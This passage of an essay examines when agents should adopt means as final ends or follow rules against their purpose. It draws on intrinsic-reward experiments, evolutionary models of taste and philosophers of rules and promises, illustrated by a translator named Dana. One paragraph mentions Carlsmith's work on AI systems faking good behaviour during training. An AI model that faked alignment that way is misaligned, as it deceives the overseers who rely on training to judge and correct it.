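Sorg and colleagues added a bonus for doing things the bird hadn't done lately. If the bird last took the same action in the same situation *c* steps ago, the bonus is proportional to 1 − 1/*c*. A bird that shuttles between two squares repeats each action every two steps and gets half the full bonus, while one that makes a sixteen-step tour gets 94 per cent of it. This is why the bonus, unlike the robot's checkpoint reward, doesn't trap the bird in a tight loop.

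The bonus made no difference to a bird that couldn't plan at all or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, but it helped greatly at planning depths in between. At some depths, the bird with the bonus did at least as well as a bird without it that planned two steps further.

A second experiment used the same corridors. The bird could now plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until they were on the same square.

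| Bird | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Moves at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for novelty | 745 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans with that knowledge | 1,153 |

The bird with exactly the designer's goal did far worse than chance. The best reward that Sorg and colleagues found gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. Searching is only a means to worms, but a bird did best when it wanted to search for its own sake.

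In another of their environments, the middle of the grid was a dark room two squares long, and the bird couldn't tell the squares apart. Rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and out on the same side, expecting to sometimes come out on the other. It ate 138 worms per 10,000 steps. When its reward penalised it for entering places it predicted badly, it took the long way round and ate 895, close to the 903 eaten by the best bird that avoided the room.

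These results depend on a designer who can try out many rewards in simulation and knows what counts as success. They also don't show that a short planning horizon by itself calls for a new end. A follow-up, *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2011), compares changed rewards with stored values. A planner that looks *H* steps ahead can add the stored value of the situation it reaches after the last step. If that value is the true one, it accounts for everything beyond the horizon, and changing the reward can't do better. Adding it is also equivalent to using the potential-based bonus of Ng and colleagues.

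If a planner's only defect is short-sightedness, accurate stored values are enough, so the case for giving it a new terminal goal has to rest on some other defect. For example, many planners sample a few possible futures instead of examining them all, which introduces errors at every step of a plan. The planner may then be unreliable about one of two routes to the same situation. A changed reward can distinguish the two plans because it applies at each step, while a stored value at the end is the same for both.

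### Why creatures want food as well as offspring

Natural selection favors traits only for their effect on the number of surviving descendants, yet people want food, sex and warmth for their own sake, often with no thought of descendants. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this with a model of one choice. A creature can accept an option, such as a chance to eat, or reject it. It survives to reproduce with probability *p* if it accepts and *q* if it rejects. Both probabilities vary from one occasion to the next, and the creature sees only an imperfect signal of each.

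The crucial assumption is that the creature must interpret every signal by the same rule, even if some signals deserve more trust than others. Samuelson and Swinkels defend it by arguing that evolution can easily make some animals like carrots a little more than other animals do, with selection then favouring whichever do best. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body would take far more trial and error. An animal also cannot learn from its own life that famine may follow many generations of plenty.

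Let success have utility 1 and let accepting have an extra utility *y*, which is the taste for food. If *d* is the creature's own estimate of *p* − *q*, it accepts whenever *d* + *y* is above 0. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that the best *y* satisfies

E(*p* − *q*, given *d* = −*y*) = 0

In words, the creature should be undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting really are equally good on average. If its estimates are already right when it is undecided, the best *y* is 0, and it does best by wanting only offspring. (The proof assumes that a higher estimate never goes with a lower true difference on average.)

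In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and the creature sees it exactly, while *q* is always a third. The creature's signal about *q* is pure noise, but it takes the signal at face value. When it thinks the two options are equal, accepting is better by a sixth on average, and the best strength for its taste for food is a third. Working through the probabilities shows that a creature that cares only about success succeeds 50 per cent of the time. With the taste for food it succeeds 52.5 per cent of the time, and with perfect knowledge it would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. The taste recovers nearly half of the success lost to poor information, without improving the information.

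The best taste for food corrects a creature's errors in close cases, the only ones where a taste can change its choice, and doesn't measure how valuable food is. Suppose that when the creature estimates the advantage of accepting at *d*, the true advantage is on average 0.1 + 0.5*d*. If its estimates average 0.6, it is too optimistic overall, since the true average is 0.4. Yet the best taste is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, which makes it accept even more often, because it is too pessimistic in close cases. When it estimates −0.2, for example, the true advantage averages 0. If its estimates carried less information, so that 0.5 fell to 0.1, the best taste would be 1, as much as success itself is worth. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why nobody can decide to stop blinking for long, since a person is unlikely ever to have good evidence that it would be wise.

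By the same reasoning, a creature needs to value a step for its own sake only if it misjudges what the step leads to. A creature that likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it doesn't need a separate desire for courtship.

In the model, it can also be better to have desires that depend on what is in sight. Someone may have good information about the dangers of today's hunt and poor information about whether it is safe to pass up a meal. No single strength of desire for steak suits both decisions. If leaving a visible steak uneaten is unpleasant in itself, the desire is stronger at the table than before the hunt. The drawback is that such a person would rather have no cashews on the table than resist them, and their liking for a salad depends on whether steak is also available.

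This explains where such desires come from, but it doesn't show that anyone should keep them. The original end in the model is evolution's only metaphorically, and a person who wants food but not descendants isn't failing by her own standards. Dana, by contrast, chose her rate for an evening herself, for reasons she can still look up.

### The case against terminal subgoals

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* and the evolutionary model both concern agents that are bad at tracing consequences. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* argues that a capable agent gains very little from making a subgoal terminal. It responds to the claim that agents that want resources for their own sake would always outcompete agents that want them for something else, and so would be the only ones to survive.

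Its example is an agent that wants only paperclips. To make them it needs matter, to get matter it has to explore space, and to explore space it needs probes. Many levels further down, it has to lay rails for a cart of titanium and move a lever upward. Each step has to avoid undermining the ones above it. An agent that simply hoards matter needs almost the same steps, and they also have to avoid undermining one another. The paperclip agent's only extra condition, at the top level, is that the matter stay usable for paperclips. Most of the thinking goes into designing probes and factories, which is the same work for both agents.

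Arbital also gives the example of chess. The best programs search for the move that makes winning most likely. They don't have separate parts that compete to choose the next move, with one protecting the queen and another seizing the centre whatever happens.

Arbital argues that even if keeping every subgoal in line with the final end took 5 per cent more computation, a sensible agent would still do it. With 100 units of effort available, it would rather have 95 units of work towards its end than 100 units from an assistant that keeps everything for itself.

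The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, writing about whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, gives reasons to doubt that the difference is always so small. A bond trader who has absorbed the right rules of thumb will often do better than one who reasons through every trade, though the same rules might fail in another market. Carlsmith also imagines two equally able workers on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants the wages to give to animal charities, while Fred simply enjoys doing the job efficiently. Fred will probably do it better, because Bob's compassion slows and distracts him. Bob's values and abilities are mixed together, whereas Arbital's argument treats the goal as replaceable without any change in skill. Carlsmith adds that many people do excel at work they value only as a means, such as spies inside governments they despise.

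### What the check costs and what it can find

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because their examples differ in how much effort a check would take and what it would reveal. Arbital's 5 per cent is worth giving up because an unchecked hoarder is certain to lose everything. But if an unchecked assistant had only a 2 per cent chance of wasting all its effort, it would deliver 98 units on average, more than the checked assistant's 95. Arbital accepts something close to this for small tasks. It says that an efficient planner can lay rails without worrying much about what the titanium is for, provided the available methods are too limited to do distant damage.

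Whether a check is worth the time also depends on how many choices it covers. The bond trader would lose time by reasoning about every trade, but could review the rules once a quarter and again before moving to a new market. The Freeciv program made later reviews easier by storing the reason for each subgoal beside it. An agent that stores only the number has to reconstruct the reason before it can check the number.

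Accuracy can matter more than how much computation a check requires. Arbital's agent can see whether a pile of matter is still usable for paperclips, but Samuelson and Swinkels's creature would gain nothing from checking, even if it required no computation, because it would read the same signals by the same rule and reach the same wrong answer. The bird that couldn't see distant worms could plan without limit and still nearly starved. For agents like the creature and the bird, a desire for the means corrects errors that more calculation would not fix.

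Dana is closer to Arbital's agent. She knows what the rate was for, she can tell that the debt is gone, and one evening's arithmetic would cover forty decisions a year. Limited computation justifies using the €100 on a busy Tuesday when a client is waiting for an answer, but it doesn't justify going years without reconsidering it.

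## Following a rule when breaking it would do better

Dana can weigh her €100 rate against other figures, but a rule leaves her less to weigh. Suppose she decides never to work on Sundays so she can spend them with her daughter. One Sunday her daughter is at her grandmother's, Dana has no plans, and a client offers €400 for a short, easy translation. If she turns it down because of the rule, she treats the rule as if it mattered apart from its purpose.

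In his doctoral thesis, *Rules and Practical Reasoning* (1996), the legal philosopher Scott Shapiro set out a dilemma for anyone who adopts a rule for its results. If the balance of reasons is against doing what the rule requires, following it seems irrational. If the balance is in favour, the agent should act for those reasons, and the rule seems to make no difference.

The charge of irrelevance assumes Dana already knows the balance of reasons. On most Sundays the rule saves her from working it out. It may also keep her from accepting a tempting offer she would later regret, and it lets her daughter count on her being there. An argument for obeying a rule because it saves calculation may not apply to a rule that guards against temptation, or to one that other people rely on.

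### Rule worship

*Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (Smart, 1956) is the best-known attack on obeying rules for their own sake. Extreme utilitarianism, now usually called act utilitarianism, judges each action separately by its consequences and treats moral rules as rules of thumb. Restricted utilitarianism, now called rule utilitarianism, judges most actions by rules, and the rules by the consequences of adopting them.

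Smart, who defends extreme utilitarianism, imagines a rule that gives the best results in 99 per cent of cases. He thinks someone in a hurry should follow it. But if someone has worked out the consequences, has good reason to trust her calculation, and knows that breaking the rule this time will prevent some avoidable misery, Smart calls obeying it anyway "superstitious rule-worship".

John Stuart Mill compared moral rules to the nautical almanac, whose tables save sailors from doing the astronomy themselves. Smart replies that the real almanac always agrees with the full calculation, whereas moral rules have exceptions. He therefore imagines an almanac that is right 99 per cent of the time and a long calculation that is always right. A sailor with no time to calculate should use this almanac, but one who has done the calculation and found that it disagrees with the almanac would be foolish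 to steer by the almanac.

Smart makes an exception for a navigator who might have made an arithmetic mistake. Suppose the almanac is right 99 per cent of the time, the navigator's calculations are right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the almanac is right about 83 per cent of the time, so the navigator should follow it even if he can't find a mistake in his work. If his calculations were right 99.9 per cent of the time, they would be right in about 91 per cent of disagreements, and he should trust them instead.

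Bias, like bad arithmetic, can make calculating less reliable than following a rule. Smart's example is an unhappily married man who is considering divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own unhappiness and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the right utilitarian answer by trusting ordinary morality than by calculating.

Smart also separates the value of an action from the value of praising it. In his example, someone near Berchtesgaden in 1938 has no time to think and dives in to save a drowning man, who turns out to be Hitler. The rescue was wrong by Smart's standard, but he would still praise the rescuer, because praise encourages a disposition that usually does good.

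Smart can therefore approve of Dana following her rule on any Sunday when her own judgement is likely to be worse than the rule. That doesn't justify following it when her daughter is away, because Dana can easily tell that she is.

### The gap

*The Gap* (Alexander 1991) argues that the person who breaks a rule and the authority that refuses to allow an exception can both be right. It was a reply to *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer 1991), which gives the example of a minimum driving age of sixteen. The law's purpose is to keep irresponsible people from driving, but some people under sixteen would drive responsibly.

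Suppose 30 in every 100 fifteen-year-olds would drive safely, but 80 think they would. An exception to the driving ban for responsible fifteen-year-olds would put at least 50 unsafe drivers on the road, so the legislature should not include one. One of the 30 safe drivers may still have good reason to break the law, for instance to take his injured father to hospital. The legislature may also have good reason to punish him for it, because less capable drivers would take his acquittal as encouragement.

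Schauer describes a way of deciding that he calls rule-sensitive particularism, in which the agent does whatever is best in each case but counts the value of having the rule among the reasons. Alexander agrees that a rational person would decide this way. But he argues that nobody can write this into the rule as an exception, because a rule that applied unless the reasons for following it were outweighed would be almost worthless. He thinks people would make nearly the same mistakes with such a rule as with no rule.

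Schauer thinks that in the legal systems we know best, rules have presumptive but not conclusive force. Alexander takes this to mean that people should obey a rule unless breaking it would be better by more than a certain margin. Suppose the margin is 10 units. People should then break the rule if that would do 15 units more good than obeying it, after counting any damage to the rule, but obey it if breaking it would do only 6 units more. Alexander objects that the 6 units are still a reason to break it, so the margin leaves fewer cases in which people should obey a rule when breaking it would do better, but some remain.

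The margin is easier to defend as an allowance for error. If Dana tends to overestimate the benefit of working on a Sunday by 10, an apparent gain of 6 is probably a loss of 4. But then she should already have counted her bias among her reasons, and the margin only corrects her estimate.

Punishment could close the gap by giving people a new reason to obey. Sherwin (2016) points out in *The Importance of 'The Gap'* that the threat of punishment is credible only if officials are willing to punish people who may have acted rightly. Alexander thinks most of us find that hard, even when we understand why it would have good results.

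Dana has no officials, but she can still face the gap, since she both made the rule and has to follow it. She may be better at making the rule than at following it, because when she made it she could consider a whole year of Sundays without a client waiting on the phone.

### Excluding reasons, or removing the choice

In the 1970s the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that some reasons exclude others instead of outweighing them. An exclusionary reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. Suppose Dana gets an offer at midnight and is too tired to trust her judgement. Her tiredness doesn't make the offer worse, but it is a reason not to act on her present opinion of it. If her Sunday rule works the same way, it removes the fee from consideration, and a client can't change her mind by offering another €100.

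Schauer's account of rules is similar. He calls a generalisation "entrenched" when people treat it as a reason for acting even where it fails to serve its purpose. A restaurant that entrenches "No dogs allowed" will turn away a well-behaved guide dog, while one that treats it as a rule of thumb will let the dog in. Schauer regards these as two ends of a scale, with many degrees between them.

These accounts describe rule-following well, but they don't show that the restaurant should follow its policy and turn the guide dog away. When Dana is tired, Smart could accept her reason for ignoring the offer. When she is alert and her daughter is away, it is hard to see why she should exclude the fee from her reasoning. In *Exclusionary Rules*, Hurd (2018) accordingly says that Alexander's gap casts doubt on the whole idea of exclusionary reasons.

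In his thesis, Shapiro proposes a more radical solution, which is that adopting a rule removes a later decision. Once Dana has adopted her rule, she is no longer free to choose when it applies, so she isn't irrational if she follows it on a bad occasion. His evidence is that people often adopt rules they could not rationally expect to follow if they remained free. If rules didn't constrain people, he says, we would have to conclude that irrational behaviour is extremely common.

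But people do break their rules. Nothing prevents Dana from calling the client back and accepting. Shapiro himself allows that people may sometimes have to abandon a rule they have adopted, which suggests they keep some ability to choose. His evidence also has another possible explanation, since someone who takes pride in keeping her rules has a reason to follow them that he does not count.

Shapiro later argued in his book *Legality* that rationality requires people who have accepted a legal system's master plan to obey its rules. Sherwin (2014) replies in *Legality and Rationality* that it may be rational to commit to following rules in all or most cases, but not to follow them when they appear to require the wrong outcome. This is the same gap that Alexander identifies between committing to a rule and acting on it.

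### Resisting temptation

Besides guarding against mistakes, rules can help an agent that knows all the facts but whose preferences change at an awkward moment. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) gives the example of someone who watches television during a coffee break. Before the break, she would most like to watch one episode, and would rather watch none than two. After the first episode, she would most like to watch a second. Once the break is over, she returns to her original ranking and wishes she had stopped at one.

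In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) distinguishes three ways to deal with a change in preference. A myopic chooser plans to watch one episode and then watches two. A sophisticated chooser predicts that she would watch two, so she leaves the television off. A resolute chooser plans to watch one, watches it and stops.

Ulysses was sophisticated in this sense when he had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens' song. McClennen notes that this protection had drawbacks. Ulysses gave up his freedom for a time, and his crew could have mutinied while he was helpless. A resolute Ulysses would have kept to his plan without being tied up.

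McClennen argues that resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones. In the television example, the viewer prefers one episode to none before, during and after the break, but a sophisticated viewer watches none. The usual objection is that resolute choice violates separability, the principle that an agent partway through a plan should choose as it would if it faced the remaining options for the first time. McClennen replies that sophisticated viewers miss the first episode because they follow separability. Decision theorists recommend sophistication over myopia because sophisticated choosers do better, and he thinks the same argument supports resoluteness over sophistication.

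On his account, a resolute agent keeps to its plan if events turn out as it expected, but may reconsider when it learns something new about the outcomes. So resoluteness gives Dana no reason to turn down the €400, because she made her rule expecting her daughter to be at home.

*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* challenges the claim that the resolute viewer does better. She does better by the preferences she has before and after the break. But by her preferences after the first episode, the myopic viewer's way of choosing is best, because it leads to a second episode. If preferences are the standard of success, and they change, no single way of choosing is best throughout. Someone might answer that the viewer's passing preference misrepresents what she really wants. But then what she really wants already gives her a reason to stop, and she needs no special theory of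 plans.

Bermúdez (2010) similarly objects, in *Pitfalls for realistic decision theory*, that the agent has to act from a different perspective than the one from which resolute choice seems right. McClennen has shown that resoluteness beats sophistication at every moment, but this is not enough to persuade a viewer who has just finished the first episode and is comparing stopping there with watching a second.

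### The second glass of wine

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman considers a diner who likes wine but wants to work after dinner. She prefers regularly having one glass to regularly having two, so she adopts a policy of having only one. When someone offers her a second, she briefly prefers to drink it, just this once.

Bratman argues that people have limited time and attention, and that they make plans to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. Plans would be of little use if people constantly reconsidered them, so it is reasonable to have habits of leaving settled questions alone, provided those habits serve a person's ends over time. His theory has two tiers because he judges the habit by its results and the individual action by the habit. If the diner has a good habit of this kind and never reconsiders whether to have the second glass, she is rational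 not to have it.

This doesn't help the diner much once she has thought about it. Bratman believes there is still some presumption in favour of following a policy, but a present preference for a particular alternative normally overrides it. If she always put her policy first, she would be guilty of what he calls "policy worship", a term modelled on Smart's "rule worship".

Bratman's solution appeals to regret. The diner knows that she will regret drinking the second glass and be glad if she refuses it. As someone who makes plans, she normally identifies with how she will see things later, so her expected regret can undermine the authority of her present preference. Bratman also argues that her policy better represents where she stands, because it organises her life over time, while her preference for a second glass concerns only one evening.

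Dana may take the Sunday job under the test of regret, since she has no reason to expect to regret it. But the test's result depends on which later moment counts. The diner may regret the wine the next morning and, twenty years later, regret having spent so many evenings working. Bratman needs some reason to count the earlier regret rather than the later one.

Sherwin accepts that acting on an old intention can be practically rational, but doubts that it is compatible with rational belief. She cites W. K. Clifford's story of a shipowner who doubted that his ship was seaworthy but sent it to sea with passengers aboard. The ship sank, and Clifford blamed the owner for stifling his doubts instead of investigating them.

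Sherwin thinks that someone who believes following a rule will do better over time should refine that belief when she gets evidence that breaking it would do better in a particular case. She should then believe it is best to follow the rule except in this case. To follow the rule anyway, she would have to avoid or suppress that belief. Sherwin doesn't think people have to form beliefs about everything they see. The shipowner, for example, needn't count how many of his sailors are wearing blue hats.

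Dana's evidence that her daughter is away fits this argument well. A navigator who is right 95 per cent of the time is different. His calculation is evidence that the almanac is wrong, but his record is stronger evidence that he has made a mistake. If he takes both into account, he should believe the almanac, and he can follow it without suppressing anything. The diner differs from both because she isn't mistaken about the wine or about how much work she will do afterwards, so better evidence wouldn't remove her temptation.

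Sherwin's further point applies to all three. An agent that never checks its reasons for following a rule has little basis for thinking that following it is a good habit. An occasional review, like the bond trader's, would be enough.

### Promises and other practices

A rule that other people rely on has a different defence. Rawls (1955), in *Two Concepts of Rules*, distinguishes between justifying an action within a practice and justifying the practice itself. A boy asks his father why a man went to jail yesterday, and the father answers that the man robbed a bank. If the boy asks why people put other people in jail at all, the answer is that it protects everyone else. A judge gives the first kind of answer, which looks to the past, and a legislator gives the second, which looks to the future.

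Rawls uses the distinction to answer a familiar objection to utilitarianism. If framing an innocent man would deter a wave of crime, a utilitarian seems committed to framing him. Rawls replies that someone would need the authority to do this, so we should judge the institution that would grant it. He imagines an institution called "telishment", which lets senior officials condemn an innocent person whenever they think this would benefit society. Nobody could tell whether a convict was guilty, everyone would fear being next, and nothing would limit the officials' power. Even if one frame-up looked useful, the institution would almost certainly do more harm than good.

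Rawls treats promises in a similar way. People make promises so that others can plan ahead, which works only if the person promising gives up the right to weigh each case. Similarly, a chess player may think the game would be better with different rules, but can't offer this as a reason for a move. Rawls allows some excuses for breaking a promise, including that keeping it would have had extremely severe consequences, but not that breaking it was best on the whole. He thinks anyone who offered that excuse would show that they didn't understand what a promise is.

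Smart tests this defence with an example. A man dying on a desert island gets his friend to promise to give his fortune to a jockey club. After being rescued, the friend realises that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's trust in promises. Smart thinks the friend should give the money to the hospital, though he admits that he would probably keep the promise himself, and that other people would be right to condemn the friend if they found out he had broken it.

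Rawls can explain why "the hospital needed it more" isn't an excuse within the practice of promising. But the friend can still ask whether to follow the practice on this occasion, just as a chess player can ask whether to go on playing. The need for trust justifies a practice in which people don't weigh each promise afresh, but that need alone doesn't justify keeping a promise nobody will ever hear of.

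The philosopher David Gauthier asked what a person must be like for others to trust him. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* explains his argument with an example from David Hume. Two farmers could help each other with the harvest, and Farmer A's crop ripens first. Suppose each farmer gains 10 from receiving help and loses 4 by giving it. If both help, each has a net gain of 6. But once A's crop is in, he would do better by staying home than by helping B. Farmer B can foresee this, so he doesn't help A, and neither gains anything.

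Gauthier proposes that A keep his word if doing so leaves him better off than he would have been had he never given it. A gets 6 by keeping his word and would have had 0 if he had never given it, so he helps. If B knows that A decides this way, B can safely help first. A's ranking of the outcomes stays the same, so the argument avoids the difficulty about the television viewer, whose ranking changes. In 1996 Gauthier extended his test to temptation, but by 1997 he had doubts about the extension.

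The argument has a weakness even in the case of the farmers. By the time A has to act, he has already received B's help, and nothing he does can affect it. Being trustworthy was useful to him earlier, but showing that he should now act on it takes a further argument. A convincing liar might also do better than an honest farmer. Suppose B always believes an honest farmer and sometimes believes a dishonest one. A dishonest farmer gains 10 whenever B believes him, so he does better than an honest one if he fools B more than 60 per cent of the time.

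Some rules involve no such conflict. If everyone else drives on the right, you gain nothing by driving on the left. *Rational Choice and Rule-Following Behavior* argues that standard rational choice theory can't satisfactorily explain how people come to follow coordination rules like this one, but that once they do, following the rule may be consistent with the theory.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which the agent doesn't need a rule to save calculation or resist a passing temptation, and nobody is relying on what the agent does. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get or keep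 the money.

You would be willing to drink the toxin if you had to do so to get the million dollars, since it would make you ill for only a day. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can foresee this at midnight, and if you plan to change your mind, you don't intend to drink. The contract also forbids tricks such as hypnosis, or hiring someone to kill you if you don't drink.

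Kavka concludes that you can't form the intention to drink, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. You have excellent reasons to *intend* to drink but none to drink, and he thinks our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as our evidence limits what we can believe. He mentions that someone who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself might succeed, because she would have a reason to drink.

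The theories of rules and plans differ on what you should do in the afternoon. The table gives the answer each one implies if you want only the money and your health.

| Theory | Does she drink? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Smart | No | Drinking has only bad consequences by then |
| Shapiro | Yes, if her resolution works as a rule | The resolution has removed the choice |
| McClennen | Yes | Intending and then drinking was the best plan she could carry out, and nothing unexpected has happened |
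| Gauthier | Yes | A million dollars and a day's illness are better than having formed no intention |
| Bratman | No | She won't regret leaving the toxin alone |

Rawls's argument gives no answer, because there is no practice here and nobody is counting on her to drink.

Bratman agrees with McClennen about the wine but not about the toxin. The diner will later be glad that she kept to her policy, but nobody will be glad to have drunk the toxin when the money was already in the bank. His theory therefore supports willpower without requiring pointless suffering. But someone who accepts his test can predict at midnight that she won't drink, so she probably can't form the intention and loses the million. A habit of never reconsidering would win her the money, but it would also commit her to many bad plans in ordinary life.

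The person who treats keeping promises to herself as a terminal value earns a million dollars, so she does better, judged by the original ends alone, than someone who cares only about money and health. But this depends on a scanner that rewards the intention separately from the act. In most of life, people can only guess at each other's intentions, so the reward for having a firm one is less certain.

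### Is rule-consequentialism incoherent?

Rule-consequentialism, a broader form of Smart's restricted utilitarianism, judges an act by the set of rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. One objection is that it collapses into judging each act by its consequences. Oxford University Press' *Study Questions* on Smart's essay attribute to him the argument that this would happen if the rules included one telling people to act for the best.

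The usual reply is that the best set of rules wouldn't include one that let people break the others whenever breaking them would do better. People would misjudge what was best, often in their own favour, and nobody could rely on anyone else's promises. Alexander gives much the same reason for leaving broad exceptions out of the law.

The charge of incoherence is harder to answer. If rule-consequentialists want the best consequences, it seems inconsistent for them to obey a rule when they know breaking it would have better consequences. This objection extends Smart's complaint about rule worship to a whole moral theory.

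The philosopher Brad Hooker replies in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000) that rule-consequentialists don't need an overriding commitment to producing the best consequences. They may instead want to act in ways they can defend impartially to others. They can accept rule-consequentialism because it ties together their considered moral convictions and fits them better than other theories do. Following a rule when breaking it would do better then doesn't conflict with their aims. Hooker also includes a rule that requires people to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, which limits how much harm obedience can do.

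This reply removes the contradiction only for people who have the commitment Hooker describes. The consequences still determine which rules they should follow, but wanting those consequences is no longer their reason for following them. The reply doesn't help someone who adopted a rule purely as a means. For example, Dana gave up working on Sundays to be with her daughter, and Hooker's argument gives her no reason to turn down €400 for Sunday work while her daughter is at her grandmother's.

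## Adopting a final end for the sake of another end

Dana would have a reason to turn down the €400 if she had come to care about free Sundays for their own sake. Caring about them this way might be useful, because clients would find it harder to tempt her on the Sundays that matter. But it sounds contradictory to want something for its own sake because wanting it is useful, since the thing still seems to be a means.

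### Four kinds of end

In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) argues that adopting a final end for the sake of another end involves no contradiction. He distinguishes four kinds of end and illustrates three of them with a two-mile run. The run is a final end for someone who simply wants to be out running, and an instrumental end for someone who runs to stay healthy. For someone who wants aerobic exercise, it is a constitutive end, because running two miles is a way of exercising rather than a step towards it.

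Schmidtz calls the fourth kind of end a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery. A person achieves a maieutic end by coming to have other ends. His example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but doesn't know which one. She considers her options, decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school. Her maieutic end is to settle on a career, and she achieves it by making surgery her goal.

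Schmidtz argues that a person can rationally adopt a final end as a means to something else, because adopting it can have results she already wants. He accepts that a final end serves nothing further when someone pursues it, but rejects the usual conclusion that reasoning about means therefore can't justify one. Choosing surgery gives Kate the settled goal she was looking for, so the choice is rational as a means. After choosing, she is no longer looking for a career, so she can't be practising surgery in order to find one. She can now pursue surgery for its own sake.

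If Kate had become a surgeon only for the prestige, surgery would be an instrumental end, and she would lose her reason to be a surgeon if she stopped caring about prestige. Her wish to settle on a career also goes away, but it does so because she has fulfilled it, and surgery remains one of her ends.

Schmidtz doesn't assume that people can adopt final ends by deciding to. Kate may have to pick a career she is unsure of and hope to grow into it. Coming to love someone also takes time and habit. A student who feels lukewarm about every subject can still choose philosophy because she expects to find it worth studying for its own sake.

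### Choosing an end and pursuing it

Schmidtz distinguishes Kate's reason for choosing surgery as an end from her reason for pursuing it. Whether an end is final depends, by definition, on why people pursue it, not on how they came to have it. He replies that anyone who objects that surgery is an instrumental end because Kate chose it in order to have a career is confusing the two reasons.

A more careful critic could say that to choose something *as a final end* is to judge it good in itself, so the two reasons must be the same. Schmidtz answers with his own love of writing. Developing that love may have gotten him a job at a research university, and he may have known at the time that good things happen to people who love to write. He suggests that he could still want to write after he retires. If so, the reasons can differ. How often they do is a question for psychologists, and he offers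 no data.

Another objection is that Kate still values having a career, so she may still have the old end. Schmidtz distinguishes valuing a thing from having it as something to pursue. He always values his car, but if he leaves it on a hill and the parking brake fails, it also becomes something to pursue until he has secured it.

The hardest case for Schmidtz is the general wish to have things to live for, which a person never completely satisfies. Kate might be pursuing a career in surgery, and even loving her husband, for the sake of that wish. Schmidtz imagines that her husband dies in a car accident. If he had been only a means of having someone to live for, she would start looking for someone else. She can't, because she had become devoted to him in particular. The example is convincing about husbands but less so about careers, since some people change careers without much grief.

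Schmidtz also argues that no one has to be left with an end that has no justification. Suppose a person starts with only an instinct to survive. Finding things to live for strengthens her will to survive, so she has a reason to look for them. She finds them by adopting final ends, and survival then becomes a means to those ends. The reasons run in a circle, but Kate's circle includes surgery, which she wants for itself, whereas in the video game killing monsters and gaining experience were each good only for the other.

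The fact that Kate's ends support each other doesn't show that she has chosen well. Hoarding could give a miser something to live for, and living would let him hoard. Schmidtz therefore compares ends by further standards, such as whether an end suits a person's talents and is demanding enough without being overwhelming. Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, so it will never give her the sense of competence that surgery does.

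### Means that become parts of happiness

Kate has finished with her old end, but people often keep the old end after adopting the new one. John Stuart Mill discusses this case in the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He claims that people desire only happiness for its own sake, so he has to explain why some people seem to desire virtue for itself.

Mill answers that happiness has parts, and that something people first want as a means to happiness can become one of them. He compares virtue with money. Money is originally no more desirable than shiny pebbles, apart from what it will buy. Yet people often come to want to have money more than to spend it, and this desire can grow while their desire for what it buys fades. The people who earned more chocolates than they could eat may have shown a mild form of the same tendency.

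Mill thinks a means can become an end through association, without anyone choosing that change. People repeatedly experience money together with pleasures until having money becomes a pleasure itself. Mill judges separately whether such a change is good, by its effect on everyone's happiness. He approves of the love of money only until it does more harm than good, but he wants people to cultivate the love of virtue as strongly as they can.

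Critics have long complained that Mill's answer makes his main claim empty. If anything a person wants for itself counts as part of her happiness, then no desire could be a counterexample. The complaint is fair, but his account of how desires change doesn't depend on the claim. A miser can start out wanting comfort and end up wanting coins for their own sake, whether or not we call the coins part of his happiness.

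### Replacing, weighing and keeping a check

An agent that acquires a new end can replace the old one with it, hold both and weigh them against each other, or keep the old one in the background as a check on the new one.

Suppose Dana took up running because her doctor told her to exercise, and she has come to love it. An hour of running is worth 5 to her in health and 3 in enjoyment. An hour of swimming would be worth 6 in health, but swimming bores her. Later her knee wears out, and each run after that does her harm worth 10.

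| What Dana cares about | While her knee is sound | After her knee wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | Swims | Swims |
| Running, which has replaced health | Runs | Runs |
| Both, weighed each time | Runs | Swims |
| Running, with health as a background check | Runs | Runs until her next check-up, then swims |

If running has replaced health as Dana's final end, her preferences are consistent, but she ruins her knee. Kate could give up her old end because she had achieved it. Nobody achieves health once and for all, so Dana can't give it up without risk.

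If she weighs both ends, a run is worth 5 + 3 = 8 while her knee is sound, more than a swim. She would still enjoy running if her doctor found that it had no effect on her health, so adding the two values doesn't count the same benefit twice. She loses 1 by her original end each time she runs instead of swimming, but health is no longer the only thing she wants.

Schmidtz describes a similar case, in which someone would be healthier if he ate broccoli for the taste rather than out of duty to his health. Schmidtz points out that this reason for liking broccoli depends on still wanting to be healthy, whereas Kate's reason for choosing surgery doesn't depend on still wanting to find a career.

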